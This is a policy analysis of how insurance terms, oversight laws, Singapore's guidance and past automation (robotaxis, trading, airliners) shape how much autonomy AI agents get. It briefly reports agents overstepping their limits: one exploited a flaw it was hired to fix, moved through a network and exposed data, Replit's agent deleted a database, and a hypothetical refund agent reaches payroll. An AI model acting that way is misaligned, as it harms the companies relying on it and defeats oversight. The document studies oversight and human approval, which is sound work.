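*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. This is very like a hack, but there is no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. The article reports that insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG are reviewing their policy wording for such cases.

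These insurers are mostly clarifying that existing cover applies rather than removing it. QBE treats AI as amplifying cyber risk and says its policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Beazley says it is developing new cover. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many companies at once. Some may also refuse to treat an expensive decision by an agent that works as designed as a cyber event.

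That last distinction could affect which permissions companies give their agents. If the refund agent may read only orders but finds a way into the payroll system, the retailer can plausibly call this unauthorised access. That claim would be harder to make if the retailer had given the agent the payroll password. Under wording like this, a company that gives its agent broad access may lose cover for some of what the agent does with it. This is a reason to narrow what the agent is allowed to do, as several deployers did after their own incidents.

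The ISO has become more restrictive on other kinds of policy. In July 2026 it confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers and start-ups sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. CSIS and Big I describe most of those below. A promotional profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join gives more detail on AIUC, and Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that had just raised $10 million.

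| Provider | Losses covered | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree on the measure and threshold in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |
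| AIUC | False outputs, data leaks, intellectual property claims and failed tool actions | Up to $50 million per customer, with independent tests for false outputs at least every three months |
| Testudo | Claims from others over AI errors, including injury, property damage and defamation | For companies using other firms' AI, without invasive audits |
| Harbor | Risk that remains after its software has blocked bad actions | Plans to monitor every agent the customer runs |

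The refund retailer couldn't use AXA XL's cover if it relied on a service such as ChatGPT. Munich Re's approach would suit it better. The retailer and Munich Re might agree on a maximum error rate of 0.5%, with Munich Re paying if the agent exceeded it. Somebody would have to keep records and check a sample of refunds to measure the error rate, but the agent could pay refunds without prior approval.

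The other conditions in the table also let an agent act without prior approval, because they concern testing and monitoring. Beazley also asks structured questions about how a company governs its AI before offering cover. Emphasizing testing and monitoring makes sense if insurers want to prevent losses, because people in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An insurer would learn more from a log of an agent's actions than from an assurance that someone had approved them.

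Insurers could still require human approval. According to Rosanes, the insurance broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to using either absolute exclusions or explicit warranties. In insurance, a warranty is usually a promise that the customer must keep for the cover to apply. For example, a retailer might have to promise that a person approves every payment above $1,000. Such a term would directly limit the agent's granted autonomy, though the retailer could keep the promise by having someone approve payments without reading them.

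Insurers will also need different controls from those they use for hacking. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents. No standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%), according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. A password check can confirm who is using a system, but not whether an authorised agent has made a sensible decision.

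Demand for this kind of cover is strong. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% said they needed insurance against AI risks. More than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for explicit cover of generative AI. But Leung and colleagues, who coded cover largely from insurers' public descriptions, warn that the actual policies might cover much less.

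### Will insurance restrict agents or free them?

CSIS predicts that insurance exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many companies treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. Its best example is from 2012, when the United States and Europe cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Exports plummeted because nearly all major ports refuse uninsured ships. Business customers likewise often refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the right insurance.

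A company using an agent faces no such barrier. Its customers may demand proof of general liability insurance, but a policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion is still a general liability policy, and both the customers and the company might miss the exclusion. Kenneally says that many companies have lost cover for AI without knowing it. A company that doesn't know about the exclusion can't restrict its agents in response.

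Large companies can also bear the risk themselves. CSIS reports that OpenAI has up to about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims against it, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies kept selling AI. A small accounting firm couldn't absorb a loss that was large for its size, so exclusions should restrain small deployers more than big ones.

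The history of cyber insurance also counts against a general retreat. Insurers removed digital losses from ordinary policies during the 2000s and 2010s, but businesses kept moving their work online. Meanwhile, a separate market for cyber insurance grew, and AIUC and its competitors hope the same will happen with agents.

AIUC predicts that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry works together on standards, incident data and monitoring. That is at least 20 times the largest limit in the table. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to go from niche to mainstream, so 2030 looks ambitious. Governments could speed this up, and China's government has already named AI as a priority for specialised insurance.

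Even a large market for AI insurance might not make agents much safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in research cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. If AI insurers behave the same way, specialist cover will extend agents' autonomy while imposing few real conditions. Companies would grant agents more permissions mainly because an insurer had agreed to pay for the agents' mistakes.

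There is little direct evidence for either prediction, and neither argument includes a documented change in what a deployed agent may do. CSIS relies on insurers' filings and the history of other industries, not on examples of companies that have cut back their agents' permissions. Why You Should Join claims that AIUC's insurance helps stalled projects go ahead, but illustrates this with a hypothetical customer-support product. AIUC has real customers, including the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, but buying a policy doesn't show that a company gave its agents more freedom as a result.

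For ordinary office work, insurance will probably affect how companies supervise agents more than whether they use them. Logs, spending limits and independent tests cost less than having a person approve every action, and they help insurers price the risk. Companies are more likely to check their insurance cover before letting an agent act alone on payments, contracts and other matters where a large loss is possible.

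Insurance could also reduce autonomy abruptly. Insurers can usually change a policy's terms at renewal, which is annual for most business policies, and many now have regulators' permission to add an AI exclusion. If one faulty model caused losses at thousands of companies, insurers that had never used their exclusions could start applying them within months. Companies that had given their agents more permissions because insurance covered the risk might then have to withdraw those permissions, even if their own agents had never made a serious mistake.

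## Laws on human oversight

Few laws limit how much an AI agent may do without a person, and most of those cover only a few sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending. Some require a person to make or approve each decision, which directly limits granted autonomy. Others require only that a person be able to intervene, so the agent may act first. Newer laws and bills often regulate the model and its developer, so they don't stop a retailer from removing every permission prompt from its refund agent.

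### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in hiring, education, public benefits, policing, border control, the courts, critical infrastructure and biometrics. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, points out that the list includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

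These rules generally don't require a person to approve each action. An AI recruitment agent could reject applicants without prior approval while a trained recruiter watches and reverses its mistakes, although other laws might forbid that. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

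An approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. As worded, the article requires effective oversight, so a recruiter who clicks "approve" without reading shouldn't satisfy it. Proving this could be hard, because the act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. An employer could document its recruiters' training and authority even if they caught as few errors as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

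No court has ruled on the point, since the duty hasn't started. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028, which negotiators had agreed on earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

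If the EU keeps to these dates, Article 14 will have applied to hiring and credit agents for four years by December 2031. Systems already on the market when the rules start may remain exempt for longer, because the rules generally apply to them only after a significant change in design.

The refund agent isn't on the Annex III list, and neither is a programming agent like Claude Code in ordinary use. The act's oversight duty therefore doesn't apply to most of the work where people have loosened control fastest.

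### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to all industries since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a loan refusal.

The right has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A lender that meets these conditions can let an agent refuse loans without staff approving each refusal first, and staff need to look only at the refusals that applicants dispute.

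Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision when a human approves it only nominally. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities state that a company can't avoid the article by inventing human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud counted as automated because human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice went further that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on the score, even though a lender makes the final choice.

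It is less clear whether Article 22 covers refunds. The authorities' guidelines treat an effect on someone's contractual rights as a legal effect, so wrongly refusing a customer her $90 might qualify. But a court could consider it too minor. Regulators are still working out how data protection law applies to agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists recent commentary from the French, British and Spanish authorities.

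In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would give agents more autonomy.

### Similar rules elsewhere

| Place and law | What it requires | Would a nominal approver be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Companies may automate most significant decisions if people can contest them and get human intervention. Sensitive data, such as health records, has tighter limits | No. A decision counts as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved |
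| China, Personal Information Protection Law | People can refuse a decision that greatly affects them if only an automated system made it | Unclear |
| California, privacy rules that bind existing users of automated decisions from January 1, 2027 | People can usually opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, or appeal to a person | No. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it and have authority to change the decision |
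| California, SB 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional must decide whether a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary | Probably not, because the professional must make the decision |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | An insurer's medical director must review each such refusal | No. The director must use independent medical judgement |
| Illinois, 2025 law on AI in therapy | A licensed professional must review and approve AI-generated treatment plans | Unclear |

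The UK has loosened its version of Article 22 to allow by default much of what the GDPR allows only as an exception. But the UK law also states explicitly that a token reviewer doesn't count as human involvement.

The American health-insurance laws limit granted autonomy more directly, but only for refusals. An insurer's agent may be able to approve treatment by itself, but a person has to make any refusal. Under a similar rule for retailers, the refund agent could pay customers immediately but would have to send every refusal to an employee. This protects customers from wrongful refusals, which are the errors a company has the least reason to look for. Agents could still handle most cases alone if most claims are valid.

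### Financial and medical regulators

Financial regulators already let software act without human approval if firms can control it. EU rules on algorithmic trading require a firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but do not require a person to approve each trade. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human validation and approval. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, but created no new legal duty.

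US regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. Software that advises a doctor can be exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) medical device rules if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. An agent that diagnoses patients by itself doesn't qualify for that exemption, so its maker would normally need evidence that it is safe and effective. This makes autonomy expensive, but the FDA sometimes allows it. In 2018 it authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images.

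Under an agreement that Utah announced with the company Doctronic in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 prescription renewals that an AI system made in each class of drugs. After that, the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Even if the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 error-free renewals.

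### Singapore's guidance

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on how much agents should do alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to a person observing an agent that needs no approval. The framework isn't binding, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide.

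IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending messages and making payments. Read strictly, this would require approval for every refund, but IMDA also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. A retailer could therefore follow the guidance and still let its agent issue $200 refunds without approval.

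Approval in name only wouldn't meet IMDA's standard. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, and to look for reviewers whose decisions are unusual. For high-risk actions, a reviewer might have to write a justification before deciding. If the reviewer can't be reached, the software should refuse the action by default.

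The companies that IMDA presents as examples still leave agents considerable freedom. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for a session, while approval to run a shell command can become permanent for a project or command. One click can authorise many later actions, although the software asks again if a command looks suspicious. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, a human resources director sets the payroll agent's limits before each monthly run, including a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Hardware then blocks any action outside those limits, and nobody needs to approve each payment within them.

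The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further towards autonomy. Its companion report on agents recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Developers would use performance data to decide when to relax them, and deployers would match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action.

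This could prevent both careless delegation and pointless checking, but it needs a reliable record of the agent's unaided work and a rule for when the developer replaces the model, since the new version has no such record. The contributors included academics, officials and people from companies that sell agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation hasn't caught up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

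China's guidance emphasises the ability to intervene. Bengio and colleagues report that a safety framework from its standards committee TC260 calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. A group of major Chinese developers has also committed to alerting users to critical operations, which lets users object but doesn't necessarily require the agent to wait for their response.

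### Rules for models

American lawmakers have focused on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports on the law's first year. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating advanced models through published safety frameworks of this kind. Such rules may make an agent safer, but they don't determine whether a retailer using the agent has to approve its actions.

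Members of Congress had made three main proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would probably change the autonomy of deployed agents least. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a June draft left most deployers outside its direct scope. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) mentions conduct "without meaningful human oversight" only in its definition of catastrophic risk. The conduct would have to be a cyberattack or amount to a crime such as theft or assault, and contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An agent that sends mistaken refunds would fall far below that threshold. Trahan has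 since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so regulators could keep a more capable agent off the market. Customers could presumably still choose their own permission settings for an approved model.

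The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating autonomy itself. It would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require AI companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On that reading, the draft would restrict the agents that developers use to build new models but not most agents in other businesses. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might lead them to ship agents with more cautious defaults.

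The government could order a dangerous model shut down almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, most of its requirements would apply to companies from around the end of 2028. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so states could still require human decisions in areas such as health insurance.

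### Will the law keep people in control?

There is a good case that oversight laws will limit agents' autonomy in high-risk work. Breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that recruits in several countries may also find it easier to keep a person in every hiring decision than to run a different process in each country. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's guide, already keeps people involved in shortlisting and final selection. Legislatures often take years to revise a law, so a rule that requires a doctor's decision in 2027 could still be in force in 2031, even if agents had become more accurate than doctors.

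Critics can reply that regulators won't enforce these rules. The EU has already postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, days before they were due to begin. The amendments that postponed them also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that helps supervise the AI Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). But *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports growing doubts that regulators have the resources they need.

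New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a discouraging precedent. It requires employers to publish bias audits of these tools, but only if the tools substantially assist or replace human discretion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit. The study couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers could decide for themselves that their tools had too little influence to count. An employer can argue that it is exempt because a person makes the final choice, even if that person nearly always follows the software.

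Compliance can also become a formality because careful review costs much more than a quick sign-off. If a recruiter earning $30 an hour has to approve an agent's decisions on 1,000 applicants, spending five minutes on each would cost $2,500, while spending ten seconds would cost about $83. Both produce a complete set of approvals, and a regulator could use time logs to tell them apart only if it requested the logs.

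Laws are more likely to limit agents' granted autonomy than their effective autonomy. Through 2031, companies will probably keep a person's name on decisions to reject a job applicant or refuse medical care, because a regulator or a claimant's lawyer could easily spot a missing name. It is much less certain that the named person will be making the decision. In programming, customer service and most office work, few current laws would stop companies from removing the approval step.

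## Earlier automated systems and published forecasts

In most office work, no law will require companies to keep approving what their agents do, so companies will decide for themselves when agents can act without approval. People have already made similar choices about taxis, share trading and airliners, and those cases show how machines gained and lost permission to act.

### Driverless taxis

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its permission within three months. On October 2, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

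On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting information about their safety. The department said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped its driverless rides in every city. It later returned to a few cities with people behind the wheel but never again carried passengers without them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

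Waymo kept its permits throughout. In March 2024, less than five months after Cruise's suspension, the commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by late October it operated in 15 American cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city, which add up to more than 3,600 cars. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo was adding that area to its service in one week of October.

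In a smaller reversal, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). In between, it recalled its software and updated it to handle road closures better (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). Its taxis kept driving themselves on ordinary streets throughout. Like Replit after its agent deleted a database, Waymo limited where its system could act but did not put a person back in charge of it.

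California's data on Waymo also show two dimensions of autonomy moving differently. The amount of driving without a person on board to take over grew quickly, but the cars needed remote help as often per mile as before. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second. Remote staff helped them 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. The share of miles without a passenger also rose, to 48%.

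There is better evidence for the safety of these cars than for that of AI agents. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 2 claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 9 for property damage, compared with 78. Even allowing for chance in such a small number of claims, Waymo's cars had at least 70% fewer injury claims than human drivers, though the company had an obvious interest in the result.

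Deaths are too rare for a study of that size. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so Waymo would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower death rate. At its recent pace in California, that would take nearly two years. Similarly, a retailer can learn within weeks how often its refund agent mishandles a refund, but it may wait years for good evidence about a rare mistake that could ruin the business.

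### Automated trading

Trading firms stopped approving many orders individually long ago, because waiting for a person made their programs too slow to compete. In 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest firms trading American shares, had new software for the eight servers that automatically sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven. On August 1, the eighth server ran an old, abandoned function that kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

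Knight's staff were watching and could step in, but they made things worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then ran the old function too.

Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days, and a rival took it over the following year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required brokers to have automatic controls on their orders. Under that rule, for example, software must block any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit. The regulator enforced automatic limits on what the programs could do, rather than requiring people to approve each order.

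Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987, and added breakers for individual shares after May 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time ends it for the day. The breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020, and automated trading resumed each time. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, but this stops only one agent rather than the whole market.

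### Airliners and the second pilot

Autopilots date from before the First World War, and in 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. On a typical flight today, the autopilot controls the aircraft most of the time. Airlines cut their flight crews as equipment improved. Long-haul aircraft of the 1940s often had five people on the flight deck, including a navigator, radio operator and flight engineer. By the 1980s, new airliners needed only two pilots.

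Crew numbers have not fallen further, although autopilots have improved for 40 years. Airbus and other manufacturers have worked on letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Supporters point to lower costs and to how little the second pilot has to do at that stage. Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot checks the first pilot's decisions and takes over if the first pilot falls ill. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded from a study it had commissioned that the arrangement couldn't yet be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included how to detect that a lone pilot had fallen asleep and how to handle toilet breaks.

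Regulators generally require any single catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, says in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Organizations that deploy agents under a lower safety standard can remove people much sooner than airlines have.

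Aviation's clearest reversal came after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, until November 2020. Boeing changed the system so that it compares two sensors, normally acts only once each time it detects a problem and can't overpower the pilots. These limits on the system's authority have remained in place since the grounding ended.

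### Where the comparison breaks down

| System | Did autonomy rise? | What reversed it? | For how long? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes, from one city to many | Pedestrian accident in 2023 and a dispute over disclosure | Permanently | Cruise |
| Driverless taxis | Yes, including freeways | Cars entering closed freeway sections in 2026 | Just over two months | Waymo, on freeways only |
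| Automated trading | Yes, until people no longer approved most orders | Faulty software in 2012 | Days, though the firm soon lost its independence | Knight Capital |
| Automated trading | Yes | Sharp falls in the market | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Everyone trading American shares |
| Airliners | Yes in flight, but two pilots remain | Two 737 MAX crashes | 20 months in the United States, with lasting limits on one system | Every airline flying the model |

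These cases make a general retreat from autonomy by 2031 look unlikely. After a failure, people usually restricted one company or one kind of activity, and the wider use of automation continued. But these are famous cases of automation that worked well enough to spread. Including machines that companies tried and abandoned would give a less favourable picture, so the table can't be used to estimate how often autonomy survives.

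A more basic difference is that a driverless taxi does one job. Waymo can count collisions per million miles, and the record from one million miles is useful evidence about the next. An AI agent may pay refunds and rewrite a database on the same day, and a good record with refunds is poor evidence that it can be trusted with the database. Its owner may also switch it to a new model before it has a record at either task.

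Agents also differ from driverless taxis in who grants permission. Waymo needs state approval to carry passengers, so officials can withdraw permission for all its driverless trips in a day. A programmer can switch off her agent's approval prompts with a keystroke, without any regulator knowing. That should let agents gain autonomy faster than taxis did, and make it harder for anyone but the agent's developer to take it back. The developer can change the defaults for all its customers in one update.

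Office agents are also cheaper to expand than driverless taxis. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October to pay for its growth. A company that has tested an agent in one office can copy it to a hundred others for little more than the cost of computing. Waymo took about six years to expand from its first driverless service for the general public, in Phoenix in 2020, to 15 cities, which is probably a poor guide to how long office agents will take.

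Agents also allow more levels of human control between full and none than self-driving taxis or automated trading systems do. Nobody can approve each turn of a taxi's steering wheel or each of a thousand orders a second, so companies that wanted speed from these systems had to stop approving individual actions. A retailer, however, can keep requiring approval for refunds above $200 indefinitely with little loss. Agents may therefore end up like airliners, where machines do most of the routine work and people make the rare decisions that matter most. But airliners still have a second pilot partly because everyone would notice a crash, whereas perhaps nobody will count the refunds if an agent wrongly refuses a thousand of them.

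### Published forecasts

Published forecasts on agents cover adoption, cancelled projects, human control and capability. Gartner issued two of the best known in June 2025, one on decisions agents would make and one on projects companies would cancel. It followed with forecasts on software in August 2025 (Gartner, 2025), governments in March 2026 (Gartner, 2026) and withdrawals of autonomy in May 2026 (Gartner, 2026). *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), which Elon University ran with the Pew Research Center, asked experts about human control in 2035.

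Two other groups have published forecasts of AI capabilities. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026) reports a poll that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in April and May and published in June.

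| Forecaster | Published | Claim | Resolves | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | June 2025 | Agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024 | By 2028 | Sells advice on choosing and managing technology |
| Gartner | June 2025 | Companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | End of 2027 | Same |
| Gartner | August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents, up from less than 5% | End of 2026 | Same |
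| Gartner | March 2026 | At least 80% of governments will use agents to automate routine decisions | By 2028 | Same |
| Gartner | March 2026 | 70% of government agencies will require explainable AI and human-in-the-loop mechanisms for all automated decisions affecting services to citizens | By 2029 | Same |
| Gartner | May 2026 | 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they find only after incidents in live use | By 2027 | Same, and the release advertises its conferences on the subject |
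| Elon University and Pew | February 2023 | 56% of 540 experts: AI systems will not be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives | 2035 | Research bodies, but respondents included developers and business leaders |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 | Campaign for a pause or slower development |
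| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | June 2026 | If most panellists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, the median expert expects this in 2050 | 2100 | Research on forecasting |

Gartner's 15% forecast comes closest to the quantity that matters here, but nobody could check it without first defining a decision. Programming agents may already have passed 15% in some companies if choosing which file to open counts, but the share may be tiny if only decisions a manager would recognise count. Agents also create decisions that nobody made before, such as which of 200 test results to look into first. These raise the agents' share even if people keep every decision they used to make.

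The May 2026 forecast is the only one in the table directly about losing autonomy. In Gartner's scheme, agents at the first level only read data, and agents at the second level draft or recommend. At the third level they can act, but a person approves every action, and at the fourth they act alone within set limits. Demoting an agent presumably means moving it down these levels, for example from the fourth to the third.

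The 40% is a share of enterprises rather than agents. If each company had 20 autonomous agents and 40% of the companies demoted one each, the forecast would come true even though 98% of the agents kept their autonomy. Those companies could also be giving other agents more autonomy. It is unclear from the wording whether the 40% covers all enterprises or only those with autonomous agents, and whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year.

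The forecast could also prove wrong even if companies restrict their agents. After the failures at Replit and the AI Security Institute, the lasting change was to limit what agents could access, and people did not go back to approving each action. On a strict reading, an agent with less access but the same freedom to act stays at the fourth level, so the restriction would not count as a demotion.

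This forecast is different from Gartner's earlier one about cancelled projects, though people sometimes confuse the two because both give a figure of 40% and a date of 2027. A company can cancel a project because it costs too much, before it has given the agent any permissions to revoke.

In its two government forecasts, Gartner expects nearly all governments to automate routine decisions and most agencies to require a human in the loop. Both could come true while agents were granted more autonomy, because the release uses "human in the loop" loosely. It describes people keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, which would let an agent decide ordinary cases before anyone reviewed them.

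In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Elon University and Pew asked whether systems would be designed so that individuals could easily control decisions in their own lives. Respondents discussed search engines, recommendation algorithms and automatic billing. Elon University calls the survey nonscientific and describes the 44% who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" that humans will have control, which mixes wishes with predictions. The 56% who answered no therefore can't be read as a probability.

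Some of the experts' reasons have held up better than the numbers. Heather Roff, who studies military technology, wrote that people become lazy about monitoring machines, and Anthropic's experiment on approval later found something similar. Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, observed that people can override search defaults but mostly don't. Marc Rotenberg, who runs a policy centre on AI, expected that within a decade, laws would set high standards for human oversight and shut down systems that didn't meet them. Europe has written such a law but has delayed its main duties until December 2027.

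### From capability to permission

The AI Futures Project expects highly capable AI much sooner than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. Lifland and colleagues at the project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The panel considered an easier milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert still expected this only in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Both figures are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

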